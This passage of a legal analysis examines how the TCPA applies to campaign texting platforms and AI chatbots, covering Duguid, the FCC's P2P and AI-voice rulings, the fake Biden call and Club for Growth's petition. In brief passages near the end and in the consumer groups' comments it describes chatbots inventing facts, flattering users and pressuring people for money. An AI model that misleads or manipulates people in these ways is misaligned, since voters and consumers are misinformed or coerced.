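Section 227(b) contains the only federal consent requirement that applies to a campaign's appeal for votes. If texts weren't calls under that section, the example campaign's 100,000 opening messages would be lawful under the TCPA even if an autodialer sent them all without any voter's consent. Federal law wouldn't require consent for the bot's written replies either, though it would still require consent for a phone call in the candidate's cloned voice. State laws and the phone carriers' own requirements would continue to apply.

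WilmerHale expects defendants in other kinds of TCPA suits to argue that a text isn't a call, since *Steidinger*'s reasoning could help them. The easiest part to reuse would be its point about what "telephone call" meant in 1991. If a telephone call had to involve sound then, a "call" to a mobile phone probably did too.

The rest of the opinion applies less well to section 227(b)'s ban on autodialed calls. The contrast between "call" and "call or message" comes from the definition of a telephone solicitation, a term the ban doesn't use. The FCC's 2003 order dealt with autodialed calls directly, so a court would have more reason to respect the agency's view on those calls than it had in a do-not-call case.

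Section 227(b)'s own wording also supports counting texts as calls. It protects numbers assigned to a "paging service" as well as mobile numbers, and many pagers in 1991 only beeped and displayed a callback number. If dialing one of those pagers was a call, a call didn't have to carry a voice to the recipient.

In 2019 Congress added a provision to section 227 about reporting "a call made or a text message sent in violation of subsection (b)." Congress would have had no reason to mention such texts if it thought that no text could violate subsection (b), though a defendant could point out that the phrase lists texts separately from calls. The provision and the reference to pagers make it more likely than not that courts will keep treating texts as calls under section 227(b), even courts that agree with *Steidinger* about do-not-call suits.

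For now, *Steidinger* binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It wouldn't have changed the legal position of Defend Our Courts, whose bot texted Wisconsin voters before the April election, because the group was asking for votes and section 227(b) would apply to its texts either way.

A campaign that sells hats gains more, because a Wisconsin voter on the registry who gets repeated texts advertising the hats can no longer bring a federal do-not-call suit. Maatman and colleagues note that the FCC can still take action. The voter could also still sue under section 227(b) if the campaign had used an autodialer.

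The next appeals ruling may come from the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ruled against a plaintiff who had sued Kendo Holdings over texts, and the case was on appeal by March, according to Faegre Drinker's *Courts in Eleventh Circuit Find No Private Right of Action Under 227(c)* (2026). This is also a do-not-call case, so the appeals court could decide it without addressing autodialed texts.

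Companies kept raising the argument in the fall. Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts* reports that in October, the real estate company Zillow asked a court to dismiss a California woman's suit the same day she filed it, arguing in part that its texts weren't phone calls.

No other appeals court appears to have ruled on the question by early December 2026, and there were no reports of a request for rehearing or a Supreme Court petition in *Steidinger*. The ordinary deadline for a petition passed in mid-October, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days.

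## Whether a texting platform counts as an autodialer

Under section 227(b), a written text needs the recipient's consent only if the sender used an autodialer. This assumes that a text is a call, as courts have mostly accepted for this section. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited autodialers to equipment that can use a random or sequential number generator, which a campaign working from a voter file doesn't need. The example campaign can therefore probably send its 100,000 opening texts without consent. The same reasoning should apply to the AI's replies, though no court or agency appears to have ruled on them.

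### Facebook v. Duguid

Congress defined an autodialer as equipment with the capacity to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and to dial those numbers.

A random generator makes up phone numbers, and a sequential one counts through them, from 555-0001 to 555-0002 and so on. Telemarketers using these generators didn't need to know whom they were calling. They could reach a hospital room by accident, or tie up every line in an office by dialing its numbers in order.

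Mass texting today mostly uses lists of known numbers. Software that stores such a list and dials it is an autodialer if the phrase "using a random or sequential number generator" applies only to "produce," but it usually isn't if the phrase also applies to "store." By mid-2020 the Second and Ninth Circuits had held that a stored list was enough, while the Seventh and Eleventh had held that it wasn't, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Application for Review of Action Taken Pursuant to Delegated Authority* (2020).

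The Supreme Court considered what counts as an autodialer in a case about Facebook security alerts. Noah Duguid received several texts warning that someone had tried to get into his Facebook account. He had never had an account or given the company his number, according to SCOTUSblog. Facebook's system sent the alerts automatically to numbers in its database. Duguid sued, a trial judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit revived it.

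On April 1, 2021, the Supreme Court ruled for Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that the phrase about generators modifies both verbs, so an autodialer must be able to use a generator either to store numbers or to produce them. A machine can use a generator to store numbers by generating a batch and keeping it to dial later. No justice sided with Duguid. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but wrote separately, SCOTUSblog reported.

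Sotomayor also wrote that Duguid's reading would cover "virtually all modern cell phones," as Courthouse News quotes her, because they can store and dial numbers. Duguid warned that a ruling for Facebook would do great harm. According to the Constitutional Law Reporter (2021), she replied that he was exaggerating, since the separate ban on artificial and prerecorded voices still applied, and that his "quarrel is with Congress." That ban offers less protection to people who get unwanted texts, because most texts contain no voice.

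The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) wrote that, after *Duguid*, a device that only stores numbers and then dials them automatically isn't an autodialer. A voter file is a stored list of particular people's numbers, so a campaign that loads one into a platform and texts everyone on it is doing much what Facebook did in that case. Under *Duguid*, a text can be fully automated without coming from an autodialer, so the Congressional Research Service's description of robotexts at one point as simply "automated text messages" can include texts that no autodialer sent.

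Some campaign texting platforms could still count as autodialers. If a campaign's software generated phone numbers, as some pollsters do to reach a random sample of the public, the campaign would need consent. Because Congress used the word "capacity" in the definition, a plaintiff can argue that a platform is an autodialer if it could generate numbers, even if the campaign never used that feature. Other plaintiffs have argued that using a random number generator to shuffle a list is enough. The Ninth Circuit rejected that theory in *Borden v. eFinancial* (2022), holding that the generator has to produce telephone numbers.

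### The 2020 ruling on P2P texting

Before *Duguid*, a campaign couldn't assume that texting from a list fell outside the autodialer rules. Since 2003, the FCC had repeatedly held that predictive dialers, which can call from a stored list, were autodialers. It had also long held that an autodialer's basic function was to "dial numbers without human intervention." In 2016 it told senders that "only manually placed text messages are permissible without prior express consent."

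A campaign texting a list of strangers could avoid the autodialer rules by having a person send each text. Peer-to-peer (P2P) platforms reduced that person's work to a single click per text.

The National Consumer Law Center said in a July 2020 press release that the industry had "invented" these platforms "to evade consumer protections." According to the law firm Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2018), the P2P Alliance, a coalition of companies and groups that provide or use the platforms, said that universities, nonprofits, businesses and political organizations often used P2P texting to reach people they already had a relationship with. But the Alliance claimed such a relationship only for non-political texts, so its explanation suits a college texting its students better than a campaign texting strangers, and the Center is probably closer to the truth about campaigns.

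Campaigns have been sued over peer-to-peer (P2P) texts even though a person clicks to send each one. Beto O'Rourke's 2018 Senate campaign in Texas faced a class action over its texts, which a spokesman said volunteers had sent legally, according to TheBlaze's *Political candidates continue spamming cellphones with texts despite consumer complaints* (2018). Many such suits targeted P2P systems, but most courts rejected the claim that these were autodialers, the lawyer Bill Raney wrote in *FCC Decision On P2P Texting Analysis* for the American Association of Political Consultants.

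The P2P Alliance asked the FCC in May 2018 to clarify that its members' platforms were outside the TCPA's restrictions. The NAACP and Vote.org supported the request. On June 25, 2020, the FCC's Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau partly granted the request in a declaratory ruling, *P2P Alliance Petition for Clarification* (2020).

Under the ruling, a platform isn't an autodialer if a person has to "actively and affirmatively manually dial" each recipient's number and send each message individually. The platform must also lack the capacity to send more than one message without a person taking these steps. The Alliance had said senders could use a prepared script, edit it or write their own message, but the bureau didn't require them to change the script.

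The bureau also decided that the number of texts a platform sends doesn't determine whether it is an autodialer. The National Consumer Law Center had argued that when people send huge numbers of texts very quickly, their involvement is so "vanishingly small as to be meaningless." The bureau answered that the TCPA was never intended to stop every kind of call, and that someone who uses equipment outside the autodialer definition isn't evading the law.

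The ruling gave campaigns less than some of their advisers suggested. The bureau refused to approve any particular platform because it didn't have enough evidence of how they worked, though Raney told consultants that the FCC had ruled that P2P systems are not autodialers. The bureau also didn't explain whether clicking a button counts as "manually" dialing a number that the software has already loaded. A literal reading of the phrase would exclude most P2P texting, since the worker doesn't dial anything. The bureau probably didn't intend that reading, because it took the phrase from the Alliance's own description of its platforms.

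The National Consumer Law Center and five other groups asked the full Commission to reverse the bureau. They pointed out that the ruling described an autodialer inconsistently, emphasizing in one paragraph whether equipment could dial random or sequential numbers without a person, and in the next whether it could use a number generator. The groups also argued that the statute concerns what the equipment can do, not how a worker sends each text. By that standard, they wrote, P2P platforms were already partly automatic, because they replied without human involvement to people who texted STOP.

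The Commission never ruled on these arguments. In October 2025 it listed the groups' request among 13 old filings it planned to dismiss unless the filers objected. The groups did not object, and on May 12, 2026, the bureau dismissed their request and ten others. It considered the filings moot or outdated, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Dismisses Eleven Petitions for Reconsideration* (2026). *FCC Dismisses 11 TCPA-related Petitions* (2026), a post on the calling-industry blog TCPAWorld, commented that *Duguid* had largely overshadowed the dispute.

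### Joe Shields's petition

Nine days later, on May 21, Joe Shields raised the issue again by petitioning the FCC to declare that a P2P system is an autodialer if it uses "a perfunctory human being for the sole purpose of clicking" a send button to transmit thousands of texts an hour.

At 2,000 texts an hour, a volunteer would click once every 1.8 seconds, which leaves no time to read a message or decide whether a particular voter should get it. Ten volunteers at that speed would finish the example campaign's list in five hours. Shields reasonably argues that this work has little in common with a person typing a number and writing a text.

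On September 4 the bureau requested public comments on the petition in the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026). Comments were due on October 5 and replies on October 19, about two weeks before the election. The request doesn't mean the FCC agreed with Shields. The same notice covered a petition from Club for Growth, a conservative political group that wanted permission to make political calls with AI-generated voices without consent.

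Club for Growth's petition got most of the attention. The FCC could rule on it as soon as late October, according to *FCC Considers Allows Political Robocalls Before Midterms, Including AI-Created* (2026), an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast. EPIC, one of the groups that had challenged the 2020 ruling, filed reply comments against Club for Growth. No major platform, campaign group or consumer organization appears to have publicized comments for or against Shields. The 2020 dispute is still the best guide to what each side would argue. Critics then emphasized speed and automation, while the platforms' supporters relied on the sender's click and the absence of a number generator.

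The FCC doesn't appear to have decided Shields's petition by early December 2026. It changed some TCPA rules in October, but those changes concerned opt-outs and banks' fraud alerts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*. The 2020 ruling was therefore still in force on Election Day.

### Could a ruling for Shields survive *Duguid*?

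A ruling in the words Shields proposed probably couldn't make a P2P texting platform an autodialer. He objects that a person plays only a tiny role in sending the texts, but the test in *Duguid* is whether the equipment uses a random or sequential number generator. Even if the FCC agreed with him and treated a P2P platform as if no person were involved, the platform would be a machine that stores numbers and texts them automatically. The Supreme Court held that Facebook's system, which also did this, wasn't an autodialer.

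The FCC also can't solve this problem by updating the definition of an autodialer. In *Duguid*, the Supreme Court said it "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology" (quoted by the law firm Severson), and an agency has no more power than the Court to rewrite a statute. Since the 2025 *McLaughlin* decision, judges in private suits don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation. A campaign sued under a Shields ruling would cite *Duguid* and probably win.

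The FCC could issue a narrower ruling that might last, declaring that a token click doesn't exempt a platform from the autodialer definition if it can generate random or sequential numbers. This would be consistent with *Duguid*, which requires a generator but didn't settle how much human help takes equipment outside the second half of the definition, the capacity to dial. The ruling would affect few campaigns, because hardly any have a reason to text generated numbers. Shields could also try to prove that a widely used platform has a hidden generator, but his proposed ruling, as the FCC quotes it, doesn't mention one.

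An FCC ruling could change how campaigns behave even if a court later overturned it. The FCC could try to enforce it in the meantime, and cautious campaigns might stop texting strangers rather than pay lawyers to fight it. A lasting federal rule against list-based texting would have to come from Congress.

*McLaughlin* also weakens the 2020 ruling, because a judge who thinks the bureau was too generous to P2P platforms can disregard it. A campaign's main defense is now that its platform has no number generator. Its backup defense is that a person clicks to send each text.

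### The example campaign's opening texts

Under *Duguid*, which binds every court in the country, the platform used for the 100,000 opening texts is an autodialer only if it can use a random or sequential number generator. If it can't, the campaign didn't need consent under section 227(b), no matter how fast its volunteers clicked.

The open questions are mostly factual. A voter who sued would need evidence about the software, which its vendor controls. If the platform had a number generator that the campaign never used, the court would have to decide whether having the feature was enough to make the platform an autodialer. It might then have to decide whether clicking "send" counts as dialing by hand. The bureau's wording helps the campaign on that point, but the bureau has never applied it to a real platform.

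If the campaign had let its bot send the opening texts, as one trade magazine's account of Convos suggests the company's clients do, no person would have clicked to send them, and the campaign couldn't rely on the 2020 ruling. It would also be ignoring the FCC's advice about manual sending. It would probably still win under *Duguid*, but that would be its only defense.

### The AI's replies

No one clicked to send the bot's replies to the 7,000 voters who wrote back. Under *Duguid*, those replies are, if anything, easier to defend than the opening texts, because each voter supplied the number by texting from it and the software had no need to generate one. The statute requires a number generator that stores or produces telephone numbers, so the random numbers that chatbots commonly use to choose their words don't make the bot an autodialer.

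The 2020 ruling is much less helpful to the campaign. The bureau had in mind a person who sends every message, and it required that the platform be unable to send more than one without that person. A bot that answers 7,000 voters can clearly do so. The campaign could argue that the voter provides the human involvement, since the bot responds only after someone writes to it. That argument makes some sense, because a reply to a question isn't a random call in the ordinary meaning of the term. But the bureau was describing what the sender does, and it didn't consider a system in which only the recipient is human.

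Adding a bot could weaken the campaign's defense of its opening texts. If one platform handles both the texts workers click to send and the automatic replies, it can send texts without a person and no longer fits the bureau's description. The campaign may then lose the protection of the 2020 ruling for all 100,000 first messages. The consumer groups relied on the same idea, that a platform's capacity matters more than how a worker uses it, when they complained about automatic replies to STOP.

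A campaign could reduce this risk by running the bot on a separate system, though a plaintiff might argue that two connected systems are one piece of equipment. That argument would matter only if the campaign couldn't rely on *Duguid*, for instance because its platform contained a number generator.

A message the bot starts on its own is harder to defend than a reply to a voter. If the bot texts a voter three days after their conversation to ask "Have you voted yet?", the campaign can't say the voter had just asked for a response. The number is still stored, so *Duguid* should protect this text too. But the FCC's advice about manual sending doesn't cover it, so the campaign would do better to have a person send such reminders.

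No court or FCC decision appears to have applied the autodialer definition to AI-written replies, so this analysis is a prediction based on rulings about other systems. Even if a court found that an autodialer sent the replies, the campaign could argue that voters consented to them by texting first.

### What the campaign could owe

If a court found that an autodialer sent all 100,000 opening texts without consent, the campaign would owe $50 million at $500 per text, or $150 million at $1,500. If the AI replies were also unlawful, five replies to each of the 7,000 voters (35,000 texts) would add $17.5 million at the lower rate or $52.5 million at the higher one. Longer conversations therefore increase the campaign's potential liability, although vendors treat them as a success.

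These totals assume that every recipient is part of the case, which in practice means a class action. If 100 voters sued individually over one text each, the campaign would owe them $50,000 at the lower rate. The higher rate is less likely because it requires a willful or knowing violation. A campaign that had checked its platform for a number generator and relied on a Supreme Court decision would have a good argument that it didn't knowingly break the law.

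At 2,000 texts an hour, a person clicking to send each one needs 50 hours to send 100,000 texts. At $20 an hour, that costs the campaign $1,000, which is low enough that it makes sense to keep paying people to click, even though the click is probably no longer legally necessary after *Duguid*.

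## Whether AI-written messages count as an artificial voice

Under the TCPA, an artificial voice has to make a sound, so the term covers messages that an AI speaks but not texts that it writes. Spoken messages count even if the AI imitates a candidate who agreed to the imitation. The FCC took this view of AI speech in February 2024, shortly after a fake call from President Biden reached voters in New Hampshire. Six months later it proposed extra notices for AI calls and some AI-written texts, but it appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn that proposal by December 2026.

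The example campaign's bot can therefore type replies to 7,000 voters without triggering the ban on artificial voices. If the bot calls the same voters' mobile phones, the campaign needs their consent.

### The fake Biden call

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice that sounded like Biden's. It told them to "save your vote for the November election," falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both.

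The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), which fined the political consultant behind the fake Biden call, shows how little the fake cost to make. Kramer wrote the script and included "malarkey," a favorite word of Biden's. An acquaintance turned it into audio with Eleven Labs software, and Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. Kramer sent the audio to a calling firm with a list of likely Democratic voters. The firm had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 that evening, about an hour after he had asked it to start.

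Kramer also chose the number that appeared on people's phones. It belonged to the household of a former state Democratic Party chair who was working to get voters to write in Biden's name. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million, or about $626 per call, for this false number, not for the cloned voice. The fine was under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids people to knowingly transmit misleading caller ID in order to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

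Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put the calls on the network, settled for $1 million. According to Inside Global Tech's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for AI-based deepfake robocalls* (2024), the FCC accused neither Kramer nor Lingo of violating the TCPA's robocall restrictions. So the fine didn't test whether a campaign needs consent to use an AI voice. If every call had gone to a mobile phone without consent, the recipients could have sought about $4.8 million under section 227(b), at $500 per call.

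Kramer also faced state criminal charges, including voter suppression, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). The League of Women Voters and three voters sued him separately, and he never appeared in court. A report and recommendation in the U.S. District Court (2025) favored the plaintiffs on all four counts, and in November 2025 a judge ordered Kramer to pay the three voters $22,500. Kramer told reporters he wouldn't pay, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine.

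### The February 2024 ruling

The New Hampshire call sped up a decision the FCC was already considering. In November 2023, the agency had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls, writing that voice cloning appeared to fall under the TCPA's existing ban. On January 16, five days before the call, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. After the call, the FCC publicly backed regulating AI voices in robocalls and adopted its ruling a week later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024).

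In the declaratory ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking. If an AI system plays recorded speech, the call uses a prerecorded voice. Either way, the usual consent requirement applies, and the caller must identify itself at the beginning of the message. No one who filed comments opposed these conclusions.

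The FCC also refused to exempt technology that claims to be "the equivalent of a live agent." A company selling conversational AI might argue that its product should be exempt because it listens and responds like a human caller, whom the ban on artificial voices doesn't cover. The FCC had rejected a similar argument in 2020 about soundboards, which let a worker listen to a call and press buttons to play recorded clips. It held that the worker's presence didn't make the clips live speech. Software choosing the words is even less likely to make a call live.

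This part of the ruling matters more to campaigns that use bots than to someone planning a recorded call like Kramer's in New Hampshire. His message was a recording, so the TCPA's restrictions on prerecorded voices already applied to it. A bot that composes its answers during a call plays no recording, so the TCPA's voice restrictions cover it only if its voice is artificial.

After *McLaughlin*, judges in private lawsuits don't have to follow the FCC's reading, but they will probably reach the same result. "Artificial voice" naturally describes synthetic speech, and the Ninth Circuit had included AI-generated sound in its description of the term before the FCC ruled.

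### Why written text isn't a voice

In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA LLC* (2023), a plaintiff who had received at least three mass marketing texts argued that they used a prerecorded "voice" because the word can mean any medium of expression, as when a newspaper gives voice to its readers. The Ninth Circuit rejected this symbolic meaning and held that a voice under the TCPA must be audible.

Manatt's *Text Message Not An "Artificial or Prerecorded Voice," Ninth Circuit Rules* quotes the court's definition of voice, a "[s]ound formed in or emitted from the human larynx in speaking." Congress wrote "artificial" before "voice," which extends the ban to imitations of human speech. The ban therefore covers cloned voices, even though the definition taken literally would exclude them because software has no larynx. It doesn't cover texts, because they make no sound.

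The FCC cited *Trim* in its 2024 ruling, borrowing the court's description of an artificial voice as "a sound resembling a human voice." It would be odd to use the same case to treat typed messages as voices. Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs read the ruling as limited to speech, writing in *FCC rules voice-cloned robocalls are covered by the TCPA* (2024) that it doesn't require consent to use AI to create text.

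Two FCC commissioners described the ruling more broadly. Gomez (2024), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, wrote that the ruling confirmed a ban on using artificial voices to make "robocalls and robotexts" without consent. Geoffrey Starks wrote that the TCPA covers voice cloning in both calls and texts.

Quoting these statements would do little to help a plaintiff suing over a campaign texting bot. Both commissioners were writing about voices, which a text can carry in an audio or video file. Separate statements also don't change what the Commission adopted, which concerns technology that generates human voices. The FCC's next proposal is a clearer sign of how it viewed typed messages, because it applied to AI-written texts only if the sender used an autodialer.

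### The August 2024 proposal

On August 7, 2024, the FCC voted to propose rules specifically for AI. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) would define a call as "AI-generated" if the caller used machine learning or similar computing technology to produce its voice or its text. The definition expressly includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The technology must process natural language, and its output must reach the recipient "over an outbound telephone call."

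The bot's replies to voters fit most of this definition, though it is unclear whether they are "outbound." The FCC wanted to exclude customer service systems that answer incoming calls, and a voter who writes to a campaign has arguably made an incoming call. But the campaign texted first, and the voter is only responding.

The FCC proposed requiring notices at two points, the first being when a caller or texter asks for consent. Anyone seeking consent to make artificial-voice calls would have to disclose clearly and conspicuously that the calls may use AI. Anyone seeking consent to send autodialed texts that include AI-generated content would have to make the same disclosure about the texts. For telemarketing that requires a signed agreement, the person signing would have to agree specifically to AI-generated content.

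The second notice would come at the start of an AI-voice call, when the caller would have to disclose that the voice was AI-generated, in addition to the caller's identity, which the rules already require. The FCC proposed no equivalent for texts, so voters would still depend on state disclosure laws to learn that they were texting with a machine.

The notice for texts would also rarely apply. The FCC explained that a text would have to come from an autodialer and also meet the definition of an AI-generated call. After *Duguid*, few platforms that text from a voter file are autodialers. If a campaign's platform had no number generator, the campaign could send 100,000 texts written entirely by AI and the proposal would not require a notice.

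The proposal was also unclear about what callers should tell people. In its explanation, the FCC wrote that callers would disclose that a person's consent "may include" AI content, but the draft rule required them to disclose that they "intend to use" it. A campaign could satisfy the first version by adding a standard line to every sign-up form, whether or not it had a bot, while the second seems to require an actual plan to use AI.

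The FCC asked for public comment on whether consent people had already given should remain valid, whether a special tone should mark AI calls, and whether people should be able to refuse AI calls while still accepting other robocalls from the same caller. It also proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities who use artificial voices to make their own calls, as long as they weren't advertising or telemarketing.

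### The consultants' objections

The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), a bipartisan trade group, opposed the proposal. It had denounced the New Hampshire call, but its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on First AI-Generated Robocall & Text Rules* argued that the FCC was regulating a technology when the problem was deception. A person can deceive voters without AI, and campaigns can use AI honestly.

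The AAPC predicted that campaigns would spend more on lawyers and data management and face more lawsuits. It thought some poorly funded campaigns would give up AI, though it offered no cost estimates. It also warned that people might hang up during the disclosure, before hearing when or where to vote, and that this would suppress speech protected by the First Amendment. People could well hang up, but those who do so because the voice is synthetic are acting on information the FCC wanted them to have.

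The AAPC argued that the definition was too broad because volunteers would be making AI-generated calls if they texted voters by hand using a script that a campaign had asked ChatGPT to draft. The definition does seem to cover those texts, and the FCC could have avoided this by distinguishing a bot that talks to voters from one that helps a person write. But the AAPC was wrong to conclude that the volunteers would have to give voters a notice. The draft rule required a notice only for calls that already require consent, and a text that a volunteer sends by hand doesn't require consent.

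In its best example, the AAPC compared two campaigns that call people to remind them to vote. One uses AI to create personalized messages in the candidate's voice, with the candidate's permission. The other plays everyone the same recording of a person. Neither voice is live, but the AAPC said only the first campaign would have to disclose its technology, a distinction it called arbitrary.

As worded, the draft rule would require every artificial or prerecorded message to disclose "whether" it used an AI-generated voice, so a campaign that recorded a human speaker might have to announce that the voice was human. The FCC probably didn't intend this, since its explanation mentions the disclosure only for AI voices.

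### The consumer groups' reply

Some consumer advocates also thought the proposal went too far. The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers* (2024), which EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Knowledge joined, opposed extra notices for simple informational calls. The four groups wrote that someone getting a medical appointment reminder doesn't care whether the voice is a recording or AI, because a person has chosen the words in either case.

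They supported the new notices for calls in which an AI holds a conversation and calls that imitate a particular person, business or government body. The groups argued that people may not realize they are talking to a machine, and that the machine may confidently give them false information. They gave the example of an AI debt collector that questions people about their ability to pay and then presses them for money.

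The groups and the AAPC disagreed most directly about cloned voices. The AAPC considered a personalized reminder harmless if the candidate had given permission. The groups would still require notice and specific consent from the voter, unless the voter had already agreed to calls from that candidate. The candidate's permission may prevent fraud, but the TCPA requires the consent of the person called, so the groups' position fits the law better.

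The groups also argued that a person who agreed to recorded calls hasn't agreed to talk with an AI, just as someone who gives a company a number for service calls hasn't agreed to sales calls. They wanted the FCC to treat consent to AI calls as covering only those that began with the disclosure. A campaign that left out the disclosure would be calling without consent, and the voter could sue for at least $500.

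Much of this reasoning applies equally to typed conversations. A bot can make up a polling place in a text as easily as on a call, and readers have even fewer clues that they're dealing with a bot. But the groups asked for the special rules only for calls with an AI-generated voice. Their legal argument relied on the FCC's powers over artificial-voice calls, which don't extend to texts sent without an autodialer.

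### No new FCC rule by the 2026 election

The FCC's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026), published in August, lists the proposal as a long-term action. The last step it records is the end of the comment period in October 2024, and it lists the next as "Undetermined." The FCC's changes to its TCPA rules in October 2026 dealt with other matters. The proposal therefore appears to have still been pending in early December, and campaigns did not have to follow it during the midterms.

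The FCC also doesn't appear to have issued anything specific to AI text conversations around July 2026, when the bots were drawing national press coverage. Its robocall proposal that month, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), concerns a database in which phone companies describe how they keep illegal robocalls off their networks. In the August agenda, the latest entry for the FCC's separate proceeding on unlawful texts is the 2024 AI proposal.

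### Typed replies, voice messages and phone calls

When the example campaign's bot texts an answer about schools, it uses no voice. The campaign needs consent for that answer only if the bot's platform is an autodialer, which is unlikely. The same rule applies if the voter's car reads the text aloud, because the voter's equipment produces the sound. The 2024 proposal, if adopted, would affect these replies only if an autodialer sent them.

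A spoken message in the candidate's cloned voice is artificial even when it is attached to a text. In the western states, *Howard* protects recordings that the recipient has to play. Elsewhere, it is uncertain whether the campaign needs consent to send one. The FCC's 2024 ruling doesn't discuss audio attached to texts, though Starks evidently thought the TCPA could cover it. The campaign could avoid the risk by sending the candidate's words as text instead.

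A campaign needs a voter's prior consent before its bot can call the voter's mobile phone and speak. This applies even if the bot answers questions, the candidate approved the voice, or a staff member listens and chooses what the bot says next. The bot must also say at the start who is responsible for the call. Club for Growth had asked the FCC to waive the consent requirement for such political calls, but the requirement still applied on Election Day.

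The campaign can use AI on the phone without this consent in two ways. A volunteer can call voters and read out answers the AI writes, because the voter then hears a live person. Squire Patton Boggs reads the FCC's ruling as not covering that kind of help. The campaign can also invite voters to phone the bot, because the TCPA restricts the calls a campaign makes, not the technology it uses to answer incoming calls.

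## The request to allow AI-voice political calls without consent

On August 31, 2026, Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, asked the FCC to let political callers call mobile phones with AI voices without the recipient's consent. The FCC doesn't appear to have ruled by early December, so campaigns needed consent for such calls throughout the midterms.

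Even if the FCC grants the request, the exemption might not last. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down an exception to the same ban because it favored calls on one subject over calls on others.

### What the petition asks for

The consent requirement appears in both the TCPA and the FCC's rules, so Club for Growth needs relief from both. The FCC pointed out in its notice that the group calls its petition a request for a waiver but also seeks an exemption from section 227(b). The exemption matters more because an agency can waive its own rules but needs authority from Congress to excuse anyone from a statute.

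The requested exemption would cover any caller's noncommercial political calls, not just Club for Growth's. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the petition borrows its limits from the FCC's rules for noncommercial prerecorded calls to home landlines. A caller could ring each line no more than three times in any 30 days and would have to offer an automated way to opt out and keep its own do-not-call list. The caller would have 10 days to act on a request to stop, according to Rouzer's *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), 2026).

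Under these terms, the example campaign's bot could phone all 100,000 people on its list three times in a month and talk to them in the candidate's cloned voice. Without an exemption, those 300,000 calls would expose the campaign to at least $150 million in damages.

The petition concerns voice calls, so granting it wouldn't change the law on a bot's typed replies. *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (Shepardson, 2026), a Reuters story, mistakenly links the petition to a system in which a person clicks "send" to transmit thousands of texts an hour. That system is described in Joe Shields's petition, which the FCC put out for comment in the same notice. The exemption might still help a campaign that texts voters an audio file, since the FCC counts texts as calls and the file would contain an artificial voice.

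Club for Growth says its calls aren't robocalls because a person starts each one before an AI agent conducts an interview, Shepardson reports. Having a person dial may keep the equipment from being an autodialer, but section 227(b) separately bans artificial voices, no matter who dials. The group wouldn't need an exemption if having a person dial were enough to make the calls lawful. In 2024 the FCC also refused to exempt AI that claims to be equivalent to a live agent.

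### The comparison with delivery, bank and medical calls

Club for Growth's main argument is about fairness. The FCC already lets delivery companies, banks and medical offices make certain automated calls to mobile phones without consent. The group's president, David McIntosh, argues that talking to a voter deserves at least as much constitutional protection as telling someone about a package, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), an Associated Press story.

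McIntosh is right that courts protect political speech more than commercial speech. But the existing exemptions cover short messages that people have reason to expect from a business they are already dealing with, and they don't depend on how valuable the speech is.

In 2012, the Cargo Airline Association asked the FCC to confirm that delivery companies could rely on a sender's word that the recipient had agreed to notifications, according to the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition* (2012). That request led to a broader exemption for delivery notifications, which the FCC granted in 2014. The exemption generally allows one notification per package, and the message can't contain advertising.

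The ABA Banking Journal explains that banks may use their exemption for fraud alerts, but for years they could call only numbers the customer had provided. A September 2026 draft order proposed also allowing numbers from a "reliable source," such as a family member authorized to use the account. The FCC adopted a change to the bank exemption in October. Medical offices can contact patients about matters such as appointments and test results, but only at a number the patient gave them and no more than three times a week.

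A campaign has no comparable relationship with a stranger whose number it takes from a voter file. Club for Growth's comparison would be much stronger if it had asked for permission to call only people who had donated or signed up to volunteer. Many of those people might already have consented by giving the campaign their number.

EPIC told the FCC that an unwanted political call to a mobile phone interrupts a person just as much as any other unwanted call, and perhaps does more harm. Before this petition, NCLC (2025) had urged the agency to keep all its conditions on exempt calls, and argued that the TCPA clearly covers calls that aren't telemarketing.

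### More languages and better polls

Club for Growth also argues that AI would help political groups reach more voters, including those who speak other languages. This would help a campaign that can't find enough Vietnamese or Haitian Creole speakers to staff its phones. But a texting bot can already answer in those languages, and the campaign usually doesn't need consent for its typed replies. So the exemption would most help voters who have trouble reading or prefer to talk.

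Rouzer warns that AI chatbots make things up and tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. A campaign would have particular trouble catching these errors in a language nobody on its staff speaks. It could record and translate the calls, but it would usually find a mistake only after the voter had heard it.

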